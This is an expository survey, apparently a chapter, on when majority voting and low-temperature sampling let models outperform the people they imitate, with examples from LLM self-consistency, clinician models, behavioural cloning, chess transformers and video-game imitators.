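The last column weights each solution's vote by the probability of its full text. This weighting removed most of the gain on GSM8K and did worse than greedy decoding on the other three. This is probably because it counts probability twice, since probable solutions already turn up more often among the samples. In the egg example, the answer 18 gets 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 and the answer 26 gets 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.021, so the lead almost disappears. Dividing each log-probability by the solution's length brought GSM8K back to 74.1%.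 The model gave its solutions similar scores by that measure, so the weighted vote was nearly the same as an unweighted one.

Voting also requires an automatic way to recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers, but two correct computer programs or proofs seldom match word for word. Arzhantsev and colleagues therefore have the model sample several lines of reasoning and then write a single answer, choosing tokens that are probable after all of them. They report that this method did better than the others they tested on programming problems and performed similarly to majority voting on mathematics.

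### When the errors agree

Voting over many samples helps when right answers agree and wrong ones differ from each other. If the most common answer is wrong, voting makes the error more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.35 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45. A single sample is right 35% of the time, but a vote over very many samples is almost never right.

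Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models for each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Both can be true because a large vote can gain more on a question than it can lose. A right answer that loses the vote had a probability below one half, so the loss on any question is less than 50 points. With four options, a right answer can win with a probability just above a quarter, so a gain can approach 75 points. The largest losses Bahuguna found were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

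Strong agreement among the samples was a weak sign that the most common answer was correct. On the questions where the samples agreed most, that answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

More votes don't help with such questions. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this for voters who are independent apart from a shared factor S, such as common training or the question itself. If each voter is right with probability p(S), the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that p(S) is below one half as the number of voters grows. Correlation also makes extra voters less useful. If the correlation between voters is γ, the vote share of n voters varies as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters, which is about ten for a thousand voters at γ = 0.1.

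Different models can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (a 2026 benchmark) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that two Qwen3 models were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer when they reasoned before answering. The models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, can answer with or without written reasoning, so Althoubi could compare the two modes using the same weights. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If three of four wrong answers are 26, for example, 6 of the 12 ordered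 pairs match and the chance is 0.5.

Reasoning raised this figure for both models on all five benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. As a result, voting did not become less useful overall. Across the eight models in the study, voting on MATH-500 recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy, for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike.

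When the majority vote over a reasoning model's solutions is wrong, often none of the solutions is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 recent competition problems to three open reasoning models and took each majority vote over 16 solutions. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one solution was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the sample contained the right answer only 43% of the time, so a better way of choosing among the solutions could not have corrected the other 57%.

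Ma and Zhang then drew eight more solutions from the same model and overruled the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. With a threshold of seven out of eight, they never overruled it. When they had the model write eight computer programs instead and ran them, a threshold of six corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct votes wrong. Programs may fail differently from written reasoning, but Ma and Zhang did not isolate the effect of running the code.

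## Can a game-playing imitator beat the players it learned from?

A player who occasionally blunders still makes sensible moves most of the time. An imitator that always plays the player's most common move will therefore avoid many of the blunders, and may win more games than the player did. Psychologists and engineers noticed the same effect in programs that imitated clinicians and machine operators, long before anyone trained a transformer on chess games.

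### Models of clinicians and clones of pilots

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed a study in which 29 clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores per patient from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to choose the weights, so each weighted sum only imitated its psychologist's ratings.

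Goldberg then compared both sets of ratings with the actual diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model's ratings correlated with the diagnoses more closely than the psychologist's own. The average correlation was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. This small advantage held for new patients. Models built from a tenth of the cases beat their psychologists on the remaining cases in 72% of the comparisons.

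A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on another day, while a formula always gives it the same rating. But a weighted sum also loses any skill that depends on combinations of scores. Goldberg expresses the balance between these two effects as

gain in correlation = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ measures how well the weighted sum reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two sums, and C is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and diagnoses that their respective sums leave unexplained. With the average values (G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77, C = 0.08), consistency adds about 0.07 and the lost skill subtracts about 0.05.

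Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, and a model of this average scored 0.33. The averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model had little left to remove. The model of the whole group therefore beat the typical psychologist but not the best one, who scored 0.39. A model of the best psychologist alone did beat that psychologist.

Goldberg's models may have done well partly because weighted sums suit this kind of problem, regardless of whose judgments they imitate. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes a case in which an admissions committee's judgments of applicants correlated 0.19 with later ratings by the faculty. Weighting test scores, grades and a measure of college selectivity equally produced a correlation of 0.48. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*,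 argues that even linear models with random weights outperform real judges.

Engineers found a similar effect in behavioural cloning, in which a program learns to control a machine from records of a person's actions. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie cites a 1969 experiment in which he and Chambers had a program learn to balance a pole on a moving cart. The program divided the possible states of the pole and cart into "boxes" and recorded whether the person pushed left or right in each. The person's pushes varied even within a box, and one wrong push could drop the pole. When the program controlled the cart, it always made the push the person had made most often in that box, so the person's errors were "averaged out".

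*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the effect in a flight simulator. Three people each flew a fixed route 30 times, from take-off to landing, which produced about 90,000 records of their control actions. A learning program turned each person's records into decision trees, then pruned them by removing branches that rested on too little data. The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly, apparently because pruning had removed the pilots' inconsistent actions. Bain and Sammut call this the "clean-up effect" and credit Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie with observing it in 1990.

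The effect was not reliable. Michie cites a review that found it in all four areas it covered: pole balancing, flight, crane control and telephone-line scheduling. But Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, says researchers observed it only "occasionally". He also says the clones often coped badly with changes to the task. A clone could also perform well without behaving like its demonstrator. In Bratko's pole-balancing experiment, a successful clone reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as the person it learned from.

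In all four areas, the best clones came from the records of a single person. One reason may be that people use different methods. Bain and Sammut point out that one pilot may hold a steady altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators. A clone trained on both pilots' records might mix the two methods badly, even if each pilot flew well.

Removing variation can also remove something the task rewards. Michie describes a version of the pole-and-cart game that awarded points mainly for driving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. The clone stayed near the middle, as the human expert usually did, and kept the pole steadier than the expert had. But its errors and corrections were too small to carry the cart across the middle, so it scored poorly.

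### Chess networks that learned from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model that imitates many chess players could beat all of them. They started with about a billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters, which they call ChessFormers, on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500.

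The networks learned to continue written records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". They received no rules and no picture of the board, so they played from the list of moves alone. This makes playing well difficult, because the position of every piece depends on all the moves so far. Other researchers had already trained language models to play chess this way, and Zhang and colleagues built their code partly on Karvonen's work on such models.

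The records also left out the players' ratings, which removed another way for an imitator to beat its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, a model trained on examples labelled with how well they turned out, so that a user can request a better result than any example achieved. The ChessFormers' training records did include who won each game, but the result came after all the moves, so nobody could use it to request winning play.

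Chess ratings predict results. If one player is rated d points above another, the usual formula for the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A player who is 200 points stronger should therefore score about 76%. Ratings rise when players do better than predicted and fall when they do worse. Lichess uses a refined version called Glicko-2, which also gives each rating a deviation that measures its uncertainty. The rating plus or minus two deviations is a 95% confidence interval.

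Zhang and colleagues measured their networks against Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable playing levels. They first had Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots, networks that imitate human players. These games gave Stockfish ratings of 1552 at level 1, 1842 at level 3 and 2142 at level 5. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level.

At a temperature of 0.001, where the network almost always plays its most probable move, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. (Zhang and colleagues give about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000 elsewhere.) At a temperature of 1, neither exceeded the highest rating in its training data. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed the highest rating in its training data at any temperature.

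For ChessFormer 1000, the difference is too large to be luck. The formula above gives these expected scores for a player rated 1450 and for one rated 1000, the best that its demonstrators could be:

| Opponent | Expected points in 100 games, player rated 1450 | Expected points in 100 games, player rated 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 1 (1552) | 35.7 | 4.0 |
| Stockfish level 3 (1842) | 9.5 | 0.8 |
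| Stockfish level 5 (2142) | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Over the 300 games, the stronger player should score about 47 points and the weaker one about 5. Most of the information comes from the games against level 1, because both players would lose nearly every game against the higher levels.

### Where the extra strength comes from

To find out how a low temperature improved play, Zhang and colleagues compared moves from the same positions:

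1. ChessFormer 1000 played 100 games against Stockfish level 1 at a temperature of 0.001, making about 38 moves per game.
2. At each of these moves, the researchers drew 100 alternative moves from the network at a temperature of 1.
3. Stockfish's evaluation function estimated the network's chance of winning after the actual move and after each alternative.
4. The difference between the actual move's estimate and the average for the alternatives was the gain from lowering the temperature in that position.

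They repeated the comparison for a temperature of 0.75.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top 3 | Among Stockfish's top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.61% | 44.00% | 56.27% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.08% | 47.84% | 60.37% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.61% | 54.26% | 66.86% |

The average gain at the lowest temperature was only 2.15 percentage points per move, but that can make a large difference over a game of 38 moves. Still, the network played Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time, and its average winning chance stayed below 50%, which fits a rating slightly below that of Stockfish level 1.

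In some positions the chance of winning rose by more than 5 points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from a relatively small number of positions. One would expect this, because weak players may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. Avoiding that blunder matters more than slightly improving the other moves.

In one example position, Black's rook is pinned to the queen, and every move except one rook move loses a lot of material. At a temperature of 1, the network spreads probability over several moves. As the temperature falls, it settles on that rook move. In another position, the queen can capture a bishop or a rook, but the opponent would then take the queen. At low temperatures, the network captures a pawn with check instead. These selected examples illustrate the effect but don't measure how common it is.

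Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature play as a majority vote among the players in the training data. After about move 15, however, most positions appear only once in the data, so each has only one vote. The network can combine players' choices only by generalising from positions that are similar in some way. Zhang and colleagues support this with a map of the network's internal states, in which games with a clear winner are separate from games that have just begun.

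Voting may not account for the whole gain. A network that predicts a game well should also infer something about the players' strength, because a player who has made 20 good moves will probably make another. If low-temperature play avoids early blunders, the game starts to resemble those of the better players in the data, and the network may then predict better moves. Zhang and colleagues exclude this possibility from their theory by assuming that every demonstrator is equally likely in every position. They mention that dropping the assumption could give an imitator another way to beat its demonstrators, but leave the question to future work.

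### Illegal moves and ratings earned against bots

A ChessFormer can write any string of characters, including an illegal move. If it failed to produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game. A low temperature makes improbable characters rarer, so it might raise the rating partly by preventing these losses. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the networks attempted illegal moves.

Allowing five tries makes such losses rare unless illegal moves are very common. Suppose each try at a temperature of 1 is illegal with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability of five illegal tries in a row is then 0.1⁵, and the chance of losing a 38-move game this way is about 0.04%. That chance rises to about 9% if the probability of an illegal try is 0.3, and to about 70% if it is 0.5. Illegal tries are probably more common in some positions than in others, which would make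 such losses more frequent than if the same average rate applied in every position.

Near a temperature of 0, the extra tries are almost useless because the network writes nearly the same move each time. If its most probable move is illegal, it loses at once. The rule therefore helps more at high temperatures, which biases the comparison against the result that Zhang and colleagues report.

Illegal moves also cannot explain how a network passed the rating limit of its training data. Lichess does not let people make illegal moves, so only the networks could lose games this way, and this can only have lowered their ratings. Such losses could help explain why the networks did not exceed their rating limits at a temperature of 1. Illegal moves could also affect the comparison of individual moves if the alternatives included them, since an illegal move can never match Stockfish's choice.

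A more serious doubt is whether the ratings would hold against people. The ChessFormers played only Stockfish, and Stockfish got its ratings from games against Maia bots, so no person played in either set of games. A rating treats strength as a single number, but results can also depend on the opponent's style. At its lower levels, Stockfish is a strong engine that sometimes makes weak moves on purpose, which is not how a weak person plays. A network could be unusually good or bad at exploiting such moves, and its rating against people would then be different.

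The calibration would have to be wrong by about 450 points to cancel the result for ChessFormer 1000, and by about 200 points for ChessFormer 1300. Zhang and colleagues give uncertainties of 45 to 59 points for Stockfish's ratings, but these reflect the limited number of games, not the difference between bots and people.

The networks also played without a clock, while people on Lichess often have only a few minutes for a whole game. With more time, those people might have avoided some of the blunders that disappeared at a low temperature. The networks would still have beaten the play in their training data, but not necessarily the best play those people were capable of.

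Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise, and that their experiments do not show new abstract reasoning. ChessFormer 1000 at its best was still weaker than many club players, and its training data probably contained most of the ideas it needed.

### A toy classifier and a reading test

Zhang and colleagues also built an artificial task in which they could control the demonstrators' mistakes. Each input was a list of 100 random numbers, and a fixed linear rule assigned it to one of 10 classes. Five artificial experts each used their own distorted copy of the rule. The researchers generated 10,000 examples, had a randomly chosen expert label each one, and trained a linear model on the labels.

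At low temperatures, the model beat the best expert when the experts' rules differed enough from one another. Unlike the people in the cloning experiments, each expert always gave the same input the same label, even when that label was wrong. The gain therefore had to come from combining experts who made different mistakes, not from removing one expert's inconsistency. Because the researchers added independent noise to each expert's rule, the experts had no shared bias that could make a wrong label the majority choice.

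The other experiment used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with questions about passages from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues ran several pretrained language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, at different temperatures. They scored each answer by whether it exactly matched the reference answer, by F1 (a measure of overlapping words), and by whether another language model judged the two equivalent. Lower temperatures improved the scores.

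This experiment shows that low temperatures also help with text that has short, definite answers. It does not show transcendence, because it did not compare the models with the people who wrote the huge variety of text they learned from. A model can improve when its temperature falls and still answer fewer questions correctly than a careful human reader.

### How predictable are human mistakes?

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the Maia networks to predict the moves that people of a particular strength make, including their mistakes. The three bots that Zhang and colleagues used had learned from players rated 1100–1200, 1500–1600 and 1900–2000. The paper describes the relation between playing strength and success at matching human moves as poorly understood. Each bot's rating from games against people could be compared with the ratings of the players it imitates,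 which would avoid the doubts about calibrating one program against another.

*Maia-2* (2024), a later version of Maia, provides more direct evidence about human mistakes. It takes both players' ratings into account, so one network can imitate players of different strengths. Its predictions were more accurate than the older Maia networks' at almost every combination of ratings. The older networks were much less accurate at predicting the moves of players outside the rating range they had learned from, which suggests that weak and strong players choose noticeably different moves.

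All the networks predicted good moves better than bad ones. *Maia-2* explains that people generally try to avoid mistakes, so their bad moves are more random than their good ones. This supports the explanation for the ChessFormers' gain, since voting helps most when errors differ from one another.

But this tendency does not hold in every position. Most weak players may choose a capture that looks free but loses the queen two moves later, and that capture would then win the vote.

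## Why does low temperature help an imitator, and when does it not?

Lowering the temperature makes an imitator play its demonstrators' most common moves more often. This helps when the most common move is better than the demonstrators' average play, and hurts when it is worse. Zhang and colleagues derived these conditions mathematically alongside their chess experiments. Their theory assumes unlimited training data and an imitator that reproduces the average of its demonstrators exactly, so any gain must come from the temperature.

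### Sampling gives only average play

Suppose k players contribute equally to the training data. Player i makes move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y | x), and r(x, y) is the reward for that move, such as the chance of winning after it. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator cannot beat the best of these players:

1. Player i's expected reward in position x is the sum of fᵢ(y | x) × r(x, y) over all moves y.
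2. The imitator makes move y with the players' average probability, (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y | x).
3. The imitator's expected reward is therefore the sum over all moves of r(x, y) × (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y | x). Adding up the moves first and the players second turns this into the average of the players' expected rewards.
4. This is true in every position, so it is also true on average over any set of test positions.
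5. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the imitator cannot beat the best player.

Step 3 works because expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so mixing two players' probabilities half and half also mixes their expected rewards half and half. If one player finds the best move 60% of the time and another 30%, the imitator finds it 45% of the time. It equals the better player only if both are equally good. This fits the chess results, in which no network passed its rating limit at a temperature of 1.

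The argument also covers whole games. If the opponent's moves give no clue about which player is at the board, a perfect imitator that sees all the earlier moves plays each game like a player drawn at random from the group. Its expected score against any given opponent is then the average of the players' scores.

### A vote among the demonstrators

Step 2 fails at low temperature because the imitator no longer makes each move with its average probability. As τ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the move with the highest average probability, or is split equally among the moves tied for highest. If each player never varied their move in a given position, a move's average probability would be the share of players who chose it, and the imitator would play the move with the most votes. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winning move only needs more votes than any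 other move, not more than half.

Low temperature can help an imitator even when each player it learns from usually chooses a bad move, if their bad moves differ. Suppose one player chooses a bad move A 60% of the time and the best move B 40% of the time, while another chooses a bad move C 60% of the time and B 40%. On average, A and C get 30% each and B gets 40%, so the imitator plays B at low temperature.

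Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator beats the best demonstrator at every temperature below some cut-off if and only if always playing the most probable move also beats that demonstrator. As the temperature τ falls, the imitator's expected reward approaches that of always playing the most probable move. If that limit is above the best demonstrator's expected reward, the imitator's is too once τ is low enough.

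The proofs apply the softmax to the probabilities themselves, so a move with probability p gets a weight of exp(p/τ) instead of the usual p^(1/τ). Even a temperature of 1 then changes the probabilities, turning 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. But both definitions of temperature keep the moves in the same order, and in both the top move's weight grows without bound relative to the others as τ approaches 0. The limit is therefore the same, so the theorem also holds for ordinary temperature, though with a different cut-off.

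The theory includes two cases in which the vote is always right. In one, a single demonstrator picks a move at random with probability ρ and plays the best move otherwise. With n possible moves, the best move has probability (1 − ρ) + ρ/n and every other move has ρ/n. Even with ρ = 0.9 and ten moves, the demonstrator plays the best move 19% of the time and each of the others 9% of the time, so an imitator at a temperature near 0 always plays the best move. The programs that learned to balance a pole from one person's records gained in much the same way.

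In the other case, k specialists each know the best move in one kind of position and play at random everywhere else. If there are n possible moves, the imitator gives the best move a probability of 1/k + (k − 1)/(kn) and every other move (k − 1)/(kn). With five specialists and ten moves, the best move has a probability of 0.28 and each of the others has 0.08. If the five kinds of position are equally common, each specialist is right 28% of the time overall, and so is the imitator at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near 0, the imitator is almost always right. It can beat every specialist only if the test includes at least two kinds of position, because with only one kind, the specialist in it would already be perfect.

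Unlimited data matters here because the best move leads by only 1/k. With 1,000 specialists and ten moves, the best move has a probability of 0.1009 and each wrong move 0.0999. Someone counting moves would need about 200,000 examples of the same position for the lead over any one wrong move to equal its standard error.

### A vote that is always right and a vote that is always wrong

Both cases also assume that mistakes are completely random. Suppose instead that there are two kinds of position, each with ten legal moves and one best move:

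- In an ordinary position, players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise err at random, so each wrong move has a probability of about 6.7%.
- In a trap position, 45% of players choose the same tempting blunder, 35% choose the best move, and the other eight moves share the remaining 20%.

| Temperature τ | Ordinary position: best move | Trap position: best move | Trap position: blunder |
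|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 37% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 27% | 73% |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | 7% | 93% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the ordinary position, the vote is always right, even though most players choose a wrong move. In the trap position, the vote is always wrong, and an imitator that samples at a temperature of 1 does better. A temperature of 0.5 does slightly better than 1, because it removes most of the random errors and the imitator does not yet choose the blunder almost every time.

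Most games presumably contain both kinds of position. If a fraction w of the positions are traps, always playing the most probable move is right in a fraction 1 − w of positions, and sampling at a temperature of 1 is right in a fraction 0.40 − 0.05w. The most probable move is right more often unless traps make up more than 63% of the positions. But a temperature of 0.5 beats both once traps make up more than about 35%. The best temperature for a set of positions can therefore lie between 0 and 1, even though the vote in any single position is either right or wrong.

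The probabilities don't show which kind of position the imitator is in. The top move has a larger share in the trap (45%) than in the ordinary position (40%), so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean a better move. Majority voting over a language model's answers fails in the same way when the model often repeats the same wrong answer.

### Invented facts and simulated demonstrators

In chess, nobody controls which mistakes people make. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled their writers' mistakes by inventing both the writers and the facts they write about. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o-mini replace the names with fictional ones. This gave them about 54,500 facts on 25,000 people, places and other things, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." Since the names were fictional,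 a pretrained language model could not already know the facts.

The experiment on random errors had four steps:

1. Each simulated expert received a personal copy of the facts. Each fact was correct with a fixed probability, which the researchers call the expert's coverage. Otherwise, they swapped one of its names for another of the same type, such as a different country.
2. The experts wrote 10 million paragraphs in total, each listing what one expert believed about one subject.
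3. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on these paragraphs, without telling it which expert had written which.
4. They had the model complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is" and counted exact matches with the true facts.

With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of them correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the individual experts, as expected from the linearity argument.

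As in Zhang and colleagues' toy classification task, each expert's errors are fixed, so the gain has to come from combining enough experts. If no two experts gave the same wrong answer, the right answer would get the most votes whenever at least two experts knew it. If each expert knows 20% of the facts, at least two would know the answer for 26% of the facts with five experts, 62% with ten and practically all with 100. The real model did worse than this, possibly because some experts gave the same wrong answer and because the model did not learn the vote shares exactly.

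These errors were random by design. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a vote among them can be wrong. The paper also describes two other ways for an imitator to beat its demonstrators, skill selection and skill generalisation.

### Learning more from people who know the subject

Skill selection depends on how much each person writes about each field. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions in their own field correctly and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If each of them writes 80% of the training text in their own field, an imitator that samples at a temperature of 1 is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 in both fields, so it beats both people without a low temperature.

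This does not contradict the proof for equally weighted demonstrators, because the weights here depend on the question. The imitator's probabilities already favour the person who is more likely to be right. The imitator would score 60% if both people wrote equally about everything, and 42% if each wrote only 20% of the text in their own field.

Abreu and colleagues derive a condition for two demonstrators, a and b. Let g_a and g_b be their shares of the training examples for a given question, and r_a and r_b their expected rewards on it. The imitator's expected reward is g_a r_a + g_b r_b. To beat b, the average of g_a × (r_a − r_b) over the test questions has to be positive. To beat a, the average of g_b × (r_b − r_a) has to be positive. Adding the two gives

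average of (g_a − g_b) × (r_a − r_b) > 0

For an imitator to beat everyone it imitates, the people who write more about a question must tend to answer it better. That isn't sufficient, though. If one person wrote more about every question and also answered every question better, the imitator still could not beat that person.

To test this, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 fields and gave each simulated expert a different level of knowledge in each. An expert who knew a fraction s of a field wrote down each of its facts with probability α × s + (1 − α), so experts wrote about every field equally at α = 0 and in proportion to how much of it they knew at α = 1. The experts knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, but with enough experts and a high α, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy rose as α increased from 0.8 to 1.

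These results appear to come from greedy decoding, so the experiment may combine selection with voting. Suppose one expert knows a field completely and 99 others know nothing about it. At α = 0.8, the 99 still write down a fifth of the facts they come across in that field, so they produce about 95% of the text about it. Sampling would be right only about 5% of the time, while greedy decoding could still be right if the 99 made different mistakes.

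### Answers that no demonstrator knew

Skill generalisation covers questions that none of the demonstrators can answer. One expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that person received, but neither knows which award the film's writer received. A vote cannot produce this answer, because nobody in the training data gives it except by luck.

Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the single facts and on 80,000 combined facts, each of which one expert knew in full. They then asked it for combined facts whose halves belonged to different experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it could first write down the intermediate name, such as that of the film's writer, it got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection, because an expert knows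 the answer to each step.

They suggest that a network learns to combine facts when memorising all the combined facts separately would be more complicated. By this count, combining should have been simpler for their model, since there were more combined examples (80,000) than single facts (about 54,500). Without the intermediate step, the model still failed on most of the test, although it had learned nearly all the single facts. Either combining facts adds a lot of complexity of its own, or the principle holds only loosely for real networks.

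### The chess network that did not beat its players

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed to outperform the players it imitated because its training data were not diverse enough. On their account, a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, so removing the mistakes leaves much better play, but a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player with random mistakes added.

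They measured diversity as the entropy of players' moves in each position, −Σ p × log₂ p, divided by log₂ of the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The average was highest for players rated up to 1000, lower for players rated up to 1300 and lowest for players rated up to 1500, as the explanation predicts.

However, this measure does not distinguish random mistakes from shared ones. The ordinary position above scores 0.86 and the trap position 0.64. If 45% of players chose the best move in the trap position and 35% chose the blunder, the score would still be 0.64, but the vote would always be right. Low diversity could mean that players make fewer mistakes or that they make the same ones.

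The researchers could also measure diversity only in common positions. They sampled a million games from each dataset and kept positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per dataset. Most later positions occur only once, so the sample covers mainly openings and some endgames. Mistakes in the middlegame decide many games, but the researchers could not calculate this entropy there.

A simpler explanation is that a rating of about 1500 may be near the limit of what a network of this size can reach from a list of moves, whatever games it learns from. All three networks were the same size, and all peaked at about 1500 or below. Training a larger network on the same games would help to show whether network size or a lack of diversity limited the ratings.

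### Imitating a strong chess engine

A very strong demonstrator makes few random mistakes, so an imitator has little to gain from removing them. The imitator still makes mistakes where it hasn't learned the demonstrator's choices. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Stockfish 16's evaluations of positions from Lichess games, with 50 milliseconds spent on each legal move. One type of network imitated Stockfish directly by learning to predict its best move from the current position. It always played the legal move to which it gave the highest probability.

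The imitator played against two networks that learned to predict Stockfish's estimated chance of winning, one after each legal move and the other in each position. Both chose the move with the best predicted result. All three networks had 9 million parameters. The ratings in the table come from games among the three and are relative to the imitator's.

| What the network predicted | Puzzles solved | Agreed with Stockfish's best move | Rating with the same number of games | Rating with the same number of examples |
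|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The imitator was the weakest of the three networks by a wide margin. Predicting the value of every move gives a network about 30 times as many examples from the same games, but the imitator trailed by about 250 points even when all three had the same number of examples. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this is largely because its training data showed only the best move and not how the other moves compared. When several moves were equally good, the label was an arbitrary choice among them, so the imitator's 56.7% agreement with Stockfish understates how often it found a good move.

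They did not rate the imitator against Stockfish. But their largest network, which had 270 million parameters and predicted the value of every move, reached a rating of 2299 in a tournament where their version of Stockfish reached 2711. With that rating gap, the network should score about 8.5 points in 100 games against Stockfish. The smaller imitator is very probably further behind.

The demonstrator was beatable, since a version of Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position reached 2935 in the same tournament. But the demonstrator probably made few of the random errors that a vote removes. The researchers also deleted duplicate positions, so each position had only one vote.

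The largest network's Lichess rating was 2895 against people but only 2299 against bots. Its demonstrator, Stockfish, was rated 2713, but almost entirely from games against bots, so the network's higher rating against people does not show that it beat Stockfish. The ChessFormers' ratings also came indirectly from games against bots. If the same gap held for weaker programs, the ChessFormers would be rated higher against people, which would strengthen the case that they beat their demonstrators. But Ruoss and colleagues measured the gap only for one very strong network, and part of it may arise because people resign lost games that bots would play on.

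### Video-game imitators that never fire

In a video game, the most probable action is often to carry on as before. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020) trained networks on recordings of people playing Atari games, the shooter Doom and six modern games. Sampling an action worked better than always taking the most probable one, though the paper mentions this only in passing and does not give the size of the difference. Even with sampling, most of the networks scored far below the people they imitated.

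Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, give a reason why sampling can help. Their network learned to play the shooter Counter-Strike from 95 hours of other people's games and a few hours of expert play. It chose actions 16 times a second, with a separate probability for each key. The probabilities of firing, jumping and reloading rarely exceeded 0.5, so a network that always took the more probable option would hardly ever do any of them.

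Suppose players always reload during a five-second lull, but nothing on the screen indicates when. The lull contains 80 decisions, so the probability of reloading is about 1 in 80 at each one. Not reloading is the most probable choice every time, even though every player reloads before the lull ends. A network that samples its actions from these probabilities reloads at least once during the lull about 63% of the time.

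When Pearce and Zhu sampled the movement keys and the mouse, the character moved jerkily and unnaturally. They therefore used the most probable option for these and sampled only firing, jumping and reloading, which needed it.

In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), imitators also had difficulty carrying out some actions that were rare in their training data. They did not have this difficulty with other rare actions, so rarity alone does not explain the failures.

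### Imitators that get stuck

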